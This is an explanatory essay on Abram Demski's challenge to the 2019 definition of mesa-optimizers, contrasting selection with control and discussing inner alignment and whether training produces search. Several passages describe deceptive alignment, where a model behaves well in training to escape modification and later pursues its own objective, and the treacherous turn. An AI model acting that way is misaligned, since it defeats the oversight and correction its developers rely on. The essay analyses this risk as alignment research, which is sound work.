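# Selection and control: Abram Demski's challenge to the definition of mesa-optimizers

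## The definition of a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined "optimizer" to address the worry that training an AI system might produce something with its own objective, different from the one its developers trained it on. Two days after the definition appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical work on AI safety, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected to it in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He thought the word covered both selection, which tries many options and outputs the best, and control, which steers along a single path as events unfold, but that the definition included only selection.

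In ordinary usage, to optimize something is to make it as good as possible by some standard. Engineers optimize a wing for lift and, more loosely, natural selection optimizes animals for reproduction. AI safety researchers have reason to ask which systems are optimizers, and how powerful they are, because a powerful optimizer working to the wrong standard could greatly change the world in ways nobody wants.

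### Optimization power

The best-known measure of strength comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and Demski took it as his starting point. It needs a ranking of outcomes by preference and some way of counting them. Let N be the number of possible outcomes, and n the number that rank at least as high as the one the process actually reached. The optimization power, in bits, is then

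log₂(N/n)

If a machine has 1,024 possible settings and a process finds the single best one, N/n is 1,024 and the process has exerted 10 bits. A process that finds the 256th best has exerted 2 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since real targets can be very small. For example, the LessWrong wiki's page on *Optimization* calculates that a one-in-a-million solution takes 19.9 bits.

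The formula doesn't account for how the process hit its target. Trying all 1,024 settings in turn scores the same 10 bits as going straight to the right one, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the formula left out the number of trials. The result also depends on whose preferences are used. Thirty coin flips produce one of about a billion sequences, and anyone who supposes afterwards that some mind wanted exactly that sequence can attribute 30 bits of optimization to it. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and required that calling something an optimizer improve predictions enough to justify the extra supposition, and that no simpler description work as well. If a coin always lands heads, for example, saying so is enough to predict the flips, without supposing that anything wanted heads.

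### What training produces

Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the usual procedure with a program that tells cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, and the task is to find a good map from those numbers to 0 or 1. The developers choose the general form of the map, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose a cost function that is high when the answers are bad. A procedure such as gradient descent then changes the parameters in small steps that lower the cost, which produces the trained model. Since the cost depends mostly on the answers, any internal procedure that gives good answers on the training examples can achieve a low cost.

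Training is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well on the training objective. They called it the base optimizer and asked whether the model it produces could also be an optimizer.

### The wording of the definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that do well "according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A trained model that fits this description is a mesa-optimizer. They used "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because this second optimizer is one level below the training process rather than one level above it. The mesa-optimizer is the whole network running this kind of search, and they warned against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

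The search has to happen inside the model while it runs. A network that predicts the results of several plans and chooses the plan with the best prediction would qualify. An image classifier generally would not, even though training searched extensively for its parameters. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a concrete example of this kind of search in TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search (a systematic look through branching sequences of actions) into the network. Its authors could imagine training producing a similar algorithm without anyone designing it in.

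"Risks from Learned Optimization" allows the model to search through single outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into actions.

The requirement that the objective be explicitly represented is harder to define. Daniel Filan, interviewing Evan Hubinger on the podcast AXRP (2021), asked him about a maze program with deliberately misleading labels. Its "utility" variable holds the length of the path, and its "maximizer" function minimizes that variable, so the program finds the shortest route rather than the longest. Hubinger answered that the objective is the negative of the labeled one. So "explicitly represented" has to mean that some quantity governs the choice among options, whatever it is called. Finding that quantity in a trained network requires tools that reveal what the computation does.

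Under the definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a bottle cap. The cap is very good at keeping water in the bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* takes the bottle cap example from Filan's post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (August 2018). Filan was arguing against definitions by which a system optimizes some quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. By that test, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle. He conceded that the example was not decisive, because Yudkowsky's extra condition already excludes it, since "rigid object of a certain shape" describes a cap more simply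 than a description in terms of aims. He therefore gave his liver as a second example. It is too complicated for a short description, and without it he would be dead and have no income, but it still seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

Filan wanted to be able to tell whether an algorithm was doing optimization before anyone ran it, which a test based on results cannot do. In the last line of his post he thanks Demski, who had come up with the definition's best-known example, the bottle cap, in conversation. Demski objected to the definition in 2019 but continued to agree that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps.

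### Two objectives, and the gap between them

A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is the standard its internal search uses. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished this from the behavioural objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour alone. They tied the behavioural objective to "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning, an idealized version of a technique that infers from actions the reward that would explain them. At first they presented this as a more formal definition. A reader pointed out in the comments on the forum version of *Risks from Learned Optimization* that nobody knows what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be. A co-author agreed, and the words "more formally" no longer appear in the forum text.

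Every object has a behavioural objective of some kind. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of acting like a bottle cap, but describing it this way isn't useful. The interesting cases are capable systems that may have no mesa-objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. They clearly play as if they are trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that internally they were mostly a collection of heuristics, with little search and no coherent objective.

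One co-author gave a reason in the forum comments for keeping the two apart even when both describe the same play. An observer who knows only that a system acts as if it wanted X has little idea when the pattern will break. But if they know that the system decides by evaluating X internally, they can at least look for failures where that evaluation stops connecting properly to the rest of the system.

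"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that the mesa-objective may not match the training objective. In its example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it is rewarded for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. If the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and red objects, it might lose its way altogether, which would be an ordinary failure, or it might navigate expertly to the red objects. The paper's concern is the second outcome, in which the agent's capability carries over to new situations but the intended objective does not.

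They called the problem of making the two objectives agree inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the developers want in the first place. On the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own lights, they wrote the relationship as

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

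Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π for a policy, O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the mesa-objective. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on O_base. O_mesa affects that score only through the policy it leads to, so two models with different mesa-objectives but the same behaviour in training score equally well. Suppose the training objective is to have a lamp lit, and pressing a button always lights it ten seconds later. A model whose mesa-objective is to produce light and a model whose mesa-objective is to press buttons will both press the button as often as they can.

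More training examples would help with some of this, but "Risks from Learned Optimization" described a case, deceptive alignment, where they might not. A model that understood it was in training could behave well so that training would leave its mesa-objective unchanged, then pursue that objective once the threat of modification had passed.

The terms are still in use. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) explains mesa-optimization as training that produces a learned optimizer with its own objective. But Hubinger's own usage has become looser. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that "models don't generalize in misaligned ways", which does not require the model to search for anything.

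Search mattered to the argument in 2019, and on AXRP Filan pressed Hubinger on why. Filan said that gradient descent selects mainly on behaviour and that nobody can say much about what goes on inside a network, so a behavioural definition ought to be easier to reason with. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent selects mainly on behaviour, but replied with a different maze example, in which a green arrow marks the end of every maze during training. A model trying to reach the end of the maze and a model trying to reach the arrow would behave the same way in training. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some kinds of internal design over others. To ask whether those biases favour optimizers, one must first say what an optimizer looks like on the inside.

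### Why expect search at all

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main arguments that hard, varied tasks would push training towards models that search. One is that search generalizes. Using Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits, they argued that doing well at a task takes some minimum amount of optimization. Either the base optimizer can supply it in advance by tuning the model, or the model can supply it as it runs by searching.

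Suppose an environment comes in k versions, each needing a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. Building a model that can do x bits of search at run time costs it f(x) of them, and it spreads the rest over the k versions as tuning. The model can aim its own x bits at whichever version it meets. The optimization applied to each version is therefore

(P − f(x))/k + x

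As k grows, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same. Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of run-time search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 versions, a model that does no searching gets 100 bits of tuning for each version, while a model that puts all 1,000 bits into search gets only 20 bits of search. With 100 versions, the tuned model gets only 10 bits for each, while the searcher still gets 20. More generally, adding a bit of search is worthwhile whenever it takes fewer than k bits to build.

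The authors called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

The model's most important assumption is that the versions have nothing in common. A heuristic that helps in half of the versions would be far more useful than the formula implies, so the model is biased towards search when real tasks share structure.

The other argument, about compression, is that training tends to favour simple models and a search procedure can be a short way to encode a complicated policy. For example, a general method for solving mazes takes much less description than a list of every turn in one long maze. A training process with a strong bias towards short descriptions might therefore find the general method even if that one maze is the only one used in training. The best chess, Go and shogi programs of the time seemed to support this argument, since they relied on a tree search that programmers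 had written by hand.

Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons why training might not produce a mesa-optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model can do it without search. Search also takes time to run, so a penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, and if a search algorithm doesn't help until most of it is in place, there may be no series of steady improvements that produces one. When Filan asked on AXRP how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, but guessed that most systems at the time were not.

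Hubinger and colleagues ultimately feared optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They linked search to this danger by also assuming that a model that searches will have a coherent objective. In a footnote, they called this assumption reasonable but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective.

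## How selection differs from control

Demski had no formal definition of either kind of optimization. In *Selection vs Control* he compared a typical example of selection, a search algorithm called simulated annealing, with a typical example of control, a heat-seeking missile, and tried to work out which of their many differences mattered.

### The algorithm and the missile

Simulated annealing searches for a good candidate in a space that is usually too large to check completely, such as the possible parameters of a neural network. It starts with one candidate and scores it. Then it scores a variation and keeps one of the two. Early in the run it sometimes keeps the worse one, to avoid getting stuck near a mediocre candidate, and it does this less often as the run goes on. After many rounds it outputs a single candidate.

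A selection algorithm can construct any option in the space and score it to determine how good it is. A bad candidate wastes a little time but does no other harm, and it doesn't affect the quality of the others. Only the final output matters. The simplest selection process is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others in a single pass. Demski thought a filter could optimize only weakly because it gets one round, and he gave natural selection as an example of how much more can be achieved over many rounds.

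A heat-seeking missile repeatedly takes heat readings and adjusts its fins to change course. It cannot compare finished flights, because it flies only one path and the full result comes too late to change anything. The readings along the way usually help a lot, though. Every turn affects where the missile ends up and which turns it can still make, since a missile that swings too wide may no longer be able to reach the target. Demski called this kind of process control, after control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems by feedback.

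A later forum post, *Control vs Selection* (2024), describes how someone could do the missile's job by selection. They would need a device that could teleport them to any point in space and back, and they would keep using it until they found the target.

### Measuring each in bits

Yudkowsky's formula, log₂(N/n), works fairly well for simulated annealing. The space of options and the scoring rule are explicit, so anyone can compare the algorithm's output with a random option.

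For the missile, N has to count outcomes that could have happened but didn't, and someone has to decide what those are. Suppose a missile hits a target of 100 square metres. If it could have landed anywhere in a region of 100 square kilometres, the target is a millionth of the space and the missile has exerted about 20 bits of optimization. But if an unguided missile fired in the same direction would have landed within a single square kilometre, the target is one part in 10,000 of that smaller space and the figure is about 13 bits, even though the flight is the same. The extra bits in the larger figure, nearly 7 of them, come from whoever pointed the launcher, not from the missile.

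The missile's objective is also uncertain. Its guidance system may contain nothing that represents "hit the aircraft". A missile that chases a decoy flare does very well if the objective is to reach the hottest thing in view, but very badly if it is to hit the aircraft. *Selection vs Control* says an observer can either try to infer an objective from the missile's behaviour or pick any objective and measure optimization power relative to it. Under the second approach, there is no correct objective.

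### Selection inside control, and control inside selection

Many real systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller in that it plays each game only once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by searching, considering many possible moves and evaluating each one separately. Demski thought that putting a search inside a controller was the best known way to make a very powerful controller.

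A controller of this kind usually searches within a model of its surroundings, so its performance can be measured against either the model or the real surroundings. A robot might plan its way out of a building by comparing 1,024 routes on a floor plan. Measured against the plan, finding the best route is 10 bits of optimization. But if that route leads through a door that builders have since bricked up, the robot never gets out. Measured against the real building, its choice is no better than any other, so it has exerted 0 bits.

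This is why Demski called the distinction, in this case, one between map and territory, meaning between a model of the world and the world itself. Measuring the robot as a selector tests its choices against the map, and measuring it as a controller tests them against the territory. (John Wentworth later made map and territory the basis of a distinction of his own, in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021).)

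Demski said that mixing up selection and control annoyed him partly because it looked like mistaking the map for the territory. In the comments, he described how researchers might make this mistake. Someone testing an AI in a simulated toy world gives it exact facts about that world as a shortcut, intending to have it learn such facts itself one day. Other researchers mistake the AI for a search technique that needs an explicit model and compare it with other search techniques. It may do badly because of design choices that only make sense for a controller.

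Selection also produces controllers. Engineers can train a network to steer a robot by running it many times in a physics simulation, where each trial takes few resources. Evolution similarly selects sets of genes by whether they survive in the real world.

David Manheim, who wrote four posts about *Selection vs Control* in July and August 2019, applied the distinction to mesa-optimizers and concluded that they are control systems built within selection systems. The base optimizer tries out candidates using few resources and usually without side effects. The system it outputs then optimizes in a setting where its actions may have side effects and where it can't always start again after failing.

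Manheim, however, used "mesa-optimizer" more broadly than Hubinger and colleagues. He applied it to a rocket's guidance system that follows simplified physics to stay near a path chosen in advance. If that system doesn't search, it isn't a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition. His claim is more accurate as a description of the job a trained agent does. One of Hubinger's co-authors made a similar point in the comments on *Selection vs Control*, writing that an agent trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for its actions) is always "in a controller-shaped context". The agent may or may not do that job by searching.

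Control can also be nested inside selection, because a good search algorithm has to choose well what to evaluate next. For example, if a model has six parameters with ten possible values each, checking every combination takes a million evaluations. An algorithm that follows the slope downhill might need only a few dozen, provided it doesn't get stuck in a dip along the way. Demski regarded choosing what to evaluate as control, because each evaluation uses computing time that the algorithm can't get back, and its target is to find a good option quickly.

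The controller inside the search can contain a search of its own. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms build a statistical model of which options tend to score well, and an algorithm could in principle use a model like that to plan a series of tests, much as a scientist plans experiments. Demski thought this was worth doing only when each evaluation takes a lot of resources, since the planning usually uses more than it saves.

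### The cost of checking an option

With so much nesting, a test that separates selection from control would help. Demski tried several, starting with the quality of the feedback. In his typical search, the algorithm can score any option perfectly, and the only difficulty is the number of options. A controller can't know the full outcome until it is too late.

He took this idea to both extremes. If scoring an option takes almost no resources, an algorithm can score all of them and output the best. As scoring takes more resources, the algorithm can score fewer options and has to choose them more carefully. If scoring takes infinite resources, the algorithm can't compare options at all. The process is then pure control, in which the algorithm outputs a single option and uses whatever information it has about the objective to make that option good.

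But there are exceptions on both sides. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a small random sample of the data, so its feedback is imperfect. A program that searches a game tree looks some way ahead and estimates how good a move is, because working it out exactly would generally take too much computation. Demski still considered both to be clearly selection. A thermostat with a perfect reading of the room's temperature would still be a controller.

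One commenter thought Demski had the case where search would take unlimited resources backwards. The commenter argued that people search when they can't do control theory, rather than turning to control when they can't search. Someone who wants to heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F could simulate many patterns of switching the heater on and off, but none will beat leaving it on while the water is too cold and off when it is too hot, so there is no need to search. Search becomes useful when it is hard to tell whether an action helps. A cook, for example, may not discover until the dish is finished that it had too much of one ingredient from the start.

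Demski agreed with most of this but disputed the idea that search suits unfamiliar situations and control suits familiar ones. He replied that search works best with a good model of the situation. His extreme case was chess, which has known rules, no randomness and no hidden information. Someone who knows little about a situation can't build an optimal controller for it, but can't set up a useful search either. He also saw no need to choose between search and control. People add a search to a controller when they have no direct rule for what to do, and add a controller to a search when simple searching gets too slow.

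The commenter then claimed, more narrowly, that people search through simulated outcomes when they are unsure how to do the mathematics. Chess is consistent with that, since the rules determine which moves are best but nobody has a formula for finding them. This narrower objection seems largely right, and it matters for the definition of a mesa-optimizer. If a control problem has a known solution, a system that applies it directly can do as well as any search, or better, so the absence of search is not evidence that a system is weak.

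Manheim added a third category, direct solution, for problems that someone can simply solve. For example, if a shop sells 100 − p items a day at a price of p dollars, it takes in p(100 − p) dollars a day. The owner could try many prices and keep the best, which would be selection, or use calculus to find that p = 50 brings in the most, without trying any prices.

He also thought that selection and control were the ends of something like a continuum, and illustrated this with the development of a rocket. The designers start with simplified equations that they can solve directly. Then they simulate many designs, which is still fairly cheap, and build and test some of them, often to destruction. Finally they launch one, and its guidance system must work on its only flight. The cost of a trial rises at every stage. But the guidance system has to calculate in real time, so Manheim judged that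 its method was closer to the direct solution of the first stage than to simulation.

Direct solution may not need its own category. A reader asked Manheim whether it was a property of the problem or of the algorithm, and would have kept it under selection. Manheim also classed the tree search in game-playing programs as direct solution, reasoning that it plays positions forward and leaves the evaluation to another part of the program. Demski had treated the same kind of search as a clear case of selection.

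### Choices that affect later choices

Demski's next test was whether one choice affects later ones. In selection, every option stays available, and looking at one doesn't change how good another will be. In control, an early choice can make later options better or worse, or remove them altogether. He didn't treat algorithms that consider only small changes to their current candidate as an exception, because that limit comes from the algorithm itself and the other options remain available.

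The test fails on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with different, unknown odds. Pulling a lever doesn't change any of the machines, so the test would classify the problem as selection. Demski considered it control, because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull. Suppose one machine pays a dollar 60 per cent of the time, another pays a dollar 40 per cent of the time, and the gambler has 1,000 pulls. Someone who only wanted to know which machine was better could pull each one 500 times. A gambler who did that would make about $100 less than by playing the better machine throughout, and so has to weigh what each pull might reveal against what it is likely to cost.

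### Offline and online

The bandit example suggests that the distinction depends on whether results count along the way. Computer scientists call an algorithm offline if it works through a problem and delivers an answer at the end, and online if it has to act as events come in. Demski used the words slightly differently, calling optimization offline if only the end result matters and online if every outcome does.

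Training a neural network is normally offline in this sense. The network can be useless for millions of steps, as long as it eventually becomes useful. A website operator would be reluctant to train a network on live visitors, even if the network started out acceptably good, because gradient descent can make a model much worse before making it better. An online process may also have to handle changes in the world while it runs.

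Demski thought this was the best of the tests so far, and that it explained some real confusion. Researchers originally developed reinforcement learning for online problems, where an agent learns as it acts. By 2019 they often used it offline, to produce an agent that they would then deploy. Used this way, it competes with any other method of producing a good agent. That made Demski less surprised that black-box optimization, which adjusts a system using only its overall score, beat it on some problems.

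His counterexample was natural selection. He considered it obviously a selection process, yet if it must be classed as either online or offline, it looks much more online. It has no end point at which it produces a result, and the organisms it selects among live and die in the real world.

Two commenters questioned the "obviously". One went through Demski's list of what selection involves and granted only that evolution gets direct feedback on each candidate. Evolution can only modify organisms that already exist, the commenter argued, and an organism's fitness depends heavily on what evolution has already produced, because other organisms make up much of its environment. Evolution also has no final output, only the current population. The other commenter did not grant even the direct feedback, and added that evolution can't go back and can't reach most possible organisms.

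If they are right, natural selection is no longer a counterexample and the offline test still holds. Demski had already answered the point about small modifications, but the post gives no argument for calling evolution selection. The best argument is probably that evolution tries many variants at the same time and keeps the ones that do well, which a missile cannot do.

A similar dispute has since arisen over whether gradient descent counts as selection. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes between systems that predict which actions will achieve an outcome and systems whose behaviour is the product of selection, and gives gradient descent on Atari games as an example of selection. A commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it can be seen as choosing among all the small steps available, with the slope as the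 score. Demski's version of selection doesn't need a pool, because simulated annealing can work with one candidate at a time. Gradient descent therefore arguably fits his description better than evolution does.

### Two kinds of analysis

The last difference Demski considered is that "selection" describes what happens inside a process, while "control" describes how effective the process is, regardless of how it works. A selection process has a set of options, tries them and evaluates them.

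But researchers can analyze either kind of process as selection or as control. Training a network is selection, yet researchers routinely test how well the finished network handles data it has never seen, which means judging the whole process by its one output, as they would judge a missile. They can also look inside a controller for parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans, or work out what those parts would be if it had any. Decision theory treats controllers this way, and turns the controller's problem into one of calculating which option is best.

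Demski suggested that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. People usually want one kind of analysis for a given object, but for some objects they want both. For example, someone asking whether a game-playing program will beat a human opponent would analyze it as a controller, while someone studying its search through the game tree would analyze it as a selector. He admitted he was still somewhat confused about the issue.

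The co-author who commented on *Selection vs Control* agreed that selection and control were two kinds of analysis, and thought they corresponded loosely to the two objectives in the 2019 paper. Analysing a trained model as a selector gives the mesa-objective, and analysing it as a controller gives the behavioural objective. The correspondence is only loose because anyone can analyse a thermostat as if it were choosing among options, even though it doesn't generate any. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a trained network can be a mesa-optimizer only if it does generate options, regardless of how people analyse it.

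## What the search requirement leaves out

The 2019 definition requires an optimizer to search and to explicitly represent the objective it searches for. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski tested how much this excludes by going through five examples, from one that nobody would call an agent to one that most people might.

### From bottle cap to chess program

A bottle cap has no real sensors and no way to respond to its surroundings. It may do its job very well, but in a very predictable way. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off to correct it. Real thermostats store the target temperature as an explicit setting, but Demski pointed out that a device could do the same kind of job through so many sensors and corrections that no single part represented the target. He thought plants were like very complex thermostats. They achieve complicated goals in complicated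 surroundings, with no apparent target inside them.

A guided missile may also have a simple model of the world, which it uses to track its target. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but guessed that they plan by formula. A missile might calculate where its path and the target's will cross and turn towards that point, without comparing other courses. Such a missile represents an objective and calculates how to achieve it, but it isn't an optimizer by the 2019 definition because it never generates options. Only the chess program clearly qualifies, because it searches through possible moves.

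Demski thought things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. The missile is the hardest case for the definition because it fails only the search requirement, and that doesn't make it any less dangerous to the people in the target aircraft.

Demski doubted that there was one true distinction to find, though he did not say that Hubinger and colleagues had got theirs wrong. He wanted researchers to study the different kinds of system separately and work out what each means for safety. He suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that scored thermostats high, even if they did no searching, and bottle caps very low, but he didn't propose a formula.

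He also accepted that search might affect what kind of danger a system poses. A system that plans explicitly could carry out a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until behaving badly will succeed. Demski thought a controller that doesn't search might still optimize powerfully for the wrong thing, which could produce severe misalignment, but not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn. He added that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

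### Why the paper required search

The co-author who replied to Demski was Vladimir Mikulik, as the forum's collection *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* confirms. Speaking only for himself, he explained under *Selection vs Control* that the definition rested on an intuition about unfamiliar situations. A selector that receives a very different input will still choose an output that scores well on its mesa-objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. In the 2019 paper's mazes, for instance, a model that compares routes by whether they lead to something red could still find red objects somewhere new, but a model with only habits from training would probably get lost.

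Mikulik had fairly low confidence in this argument. He thought it plausible that a system could behave coherently across a very broad range of situations without selecting anything. Since behaviour is what causes harm, he would have liked a distinction based purely on behaviour, but he and his co-authors hadn't found one. He said his biggest worry about the legitimacy of concerns over mesa-optimizers was how vague everything was.

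This makes search a stand-in. "Risks from Learned Optimization" was concerned with competent pursuit of the wrong objective in new situations, and it required search on the expectation that the two would go together. Later, when others argued for a wider term, Mikulik commented that he was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that their own goals will generally differ from the reward, however one describes those goals. He admitted that he usually meant something looser by "mesa-optimizer", though he called this "sinful", strictly speaking.

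### Whether a capable controller can be simple

Demski agreed that a controller without internal search was more likely to become incoherent in new situations, though he too had low confidence in this. He thought a lot depended on how simple such a controller could be. One of the paper's reasons for expecting search was that a search procedure is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. That is no reason to expect a controller that has to store its good behaviour piece by piece.

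But it might not count against controllers like the missile, because a world model, an objective represented in it and a formula connecting the two could also be compact. Demski pointed out that such a controller might also be harder to prevent. He knew of no way to stop mesa-optimizers from arising by penalizing the computing power that search uses. If someone found one, the penalty might not affect a controller that works by formula, because it uses little computing power.

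Mikulik doubted that formulas would be enough for more complex tasks. If a rocket had to identify a good target in an area and then pick a trajectory that evaded countermeasures, he would be somewhat surprised if the best policy involved no search. He conceded that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, did well in fairly complex games without any search built in. He doubted that they had learned to search using their recurrence, the memory that carries information from one step to the next, but he didn't think it implausible.

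Demski found it extremely unclear what counts as search. He asked whether a fairly complex algorithm like the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, qualifies. Without answers to questions like that, we cannot say how sophisticated a system can get without search.

A more recent theorem, from Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), helps with part of the question. It covers families of tasks in which an agent has to predict the results of actions. An agent whose average performance on such a family is close to the best possible must have a structured internal state that makes predictions. Earlier results had shown only that optimal control can use a world model, not that it has to. Agents that are good at these tasks are therefore more like the missile than the bottle cap. Like the missile, they may also choose actions by formula, since an agent can need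 to predict without needing to compare options.

### Searchers, controllers and learners

Demski returned to the subject in August 2020, after the forum post *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* discussed agents that seemed to have learned a learning algorithm. Developers had trained the agents by reinforcement learning and then frozen their weights, the parameters that training adjusts, but the agents kept improving at a task. Demski initially took this as significant evidence that mesa-optimizers were common, but a commenter had noted that nothing showed the agents were searching.

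So Demski distinguished three possibilities. A mesa-searcher is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense. A mesa-controller steers effectively towards an outcome, whether or not it searches. A mesa-learner keeps learning after its weights are frozen, using a procedure of its own that may or may not involve search.

Demski worried more about mesa-learners than about thermostat-like controllers, because a learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and produce novel behaviour. It also seemed a bit absurd to him that training would produce a mesa-learner, since the training process is already a learning algorithm. He suggested that the training process might get rewards too rarely or adapt too slowly, so a faster learner inside the model helps. Hubinger replied with a simpler reason, which is that training can update a model only after the model has acted. If acting well within an episode requires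 learning, the model has to do that learning itself.

A model that is learning can be hard to distinguish from one that is only using what it already knows. Demski illustrated this with the weather. Suppose that most days are sunny and rain always lasts exactly two days. A predictive model will pick up this rule in training, and nobody would describe its forecasts as new learning. Now suppose that the chance of rain tomorrow rises with the length of the wet spell, from 50 per cent after one wet day to 70 per cent after two and 90 per cent after three. A model with those three numbers fixed in its weights will get better at forecasting rain as a wet spell goes on, so it will look as if it is learning from examples. Finally, suppose that the patterns themselves keep changing, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes follows a repeating sequence. To forecast well, the model has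 to work out from recent days which pattern holds. A model that does this resembles a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it may still be just a very good model of the weather.

The same doubt applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, which did better at arithmetic when its prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-3 probably recognized the task as arithmetic, which it could already do to some extent, rather than learning arithmetic from the examples. Demski wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for systems with a general-purpose learning algorithm, and said he had no idea whether the reinforcement learning agents qualified.

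Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the result needed little explanation. He had skimmed the underlying paper, which seemed to use bandit problems with new slot machines in every episode. The best policy there is to try the levers and then stick with the one that pays best. Any agent has to use its observations to decide what to do, and Shah saw no difference between this agent and a network that plays Pong by responding to the ball's position. He considered the result roughly zero evidence that networks learn to search.

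Demski accepted most of this. He admitted he hadn't read the paper, and revised his post to call the result a small amount of evidence. He still thought that systems fall on a spectrum from carrying out familiar tasks to learning new ones, and that a system's place on it matters. If a system only recognizes tasks it met in training, the training examples tightly constrain its behaviour. If it learns as it goes, they constrain it much less, and it has more room to pursue the wrong goal capably. He saw no reason why systems would stop moving toward the learning end, and concluded that inner alignment problems were probable, which doesn't depend on whether the systems search.

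### Dropping the requirement

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski went further and proposed that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" would not require search. He argued that a searcher and a non-searching controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they would be easier to guard against, but that is no reason to exclude them from the definition.

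He also thought "search" was too ambiguous to build a definition on. Trying every option by brute force is clearly search, and looking up a stored answer in a table clearly isn't. Other methods fall in between. Newton's method approaches a solution by repeated improvement, and using calculus to find one directly still takes computation. Demski proposed including the whole range rather than deciding where search stops.

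By this time Demski was also less inclined to think that treachery requires search. A controller that works by calculation can keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to plan. Training can then improve its score by improving its knowledge of the world, while its goal remains wrong. He called this separation a critical ingredient for deceptive agents.

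This suggests that the other half of the 2019 definition, the explicitly represented objective, may matter more than search. A system without such an objective might learn a bad behaviour by accident, but there is little reason to expect it to learn a second one that serves the same end. Demski took this argument seriously. He still saw effective steering as the general problem to prevent, but allowed that a successful theory might have to be about represented objectives.

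It is hard to say what the wider category excludes. Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it covers any highly competent policy. A commenter suggested just saying "competent policy" and adding that some competent policies search, some learn, some do both and some possibly do neither. Demski replied that he wanted to exclude completely myopic systems. A program that answers each question as well as it can, without regard for what happens afterwards, isn't steering the world, however competent it is. But he wasn't sure how to define "myopic". Until someone defines it, "competent policy" seems the better term, because it doesn't suggest a special kind of system.

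### Whether training favours search

Leaving out the other controllers would matter little if training nearly always produced searchers. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that training usually won't produce them. The compression argument is based on the length of a program's description, which doesn't reflect how long the program takes to run. Bogosort sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it takes 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items.

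Gradient descent works under a different constraint. The network's design fixes how much computation the model can do, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, and training adjusts the parameters to make the best use of it. Any computation the model uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. According to the post, training should therefore produce something closer to a "diffuse bundle of heuristics".

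The argument makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where search adds little overhead. It also concerns only search, so gradient descent might well favour controllers that represent outcomes and pursue goals.

John Wentworth replied that he used "search" differently, to mean a process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing actions and evaluating each one is a wildly inefficient way to do that. People working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and Wentworth thought such general-purpose tricks could make search efficient enough for training to favour it. The post's author answered that a person who directly evaluates a few dozen possibilities isn't doing much searching, and adopted Demski's word "selection" to avoid confusion.

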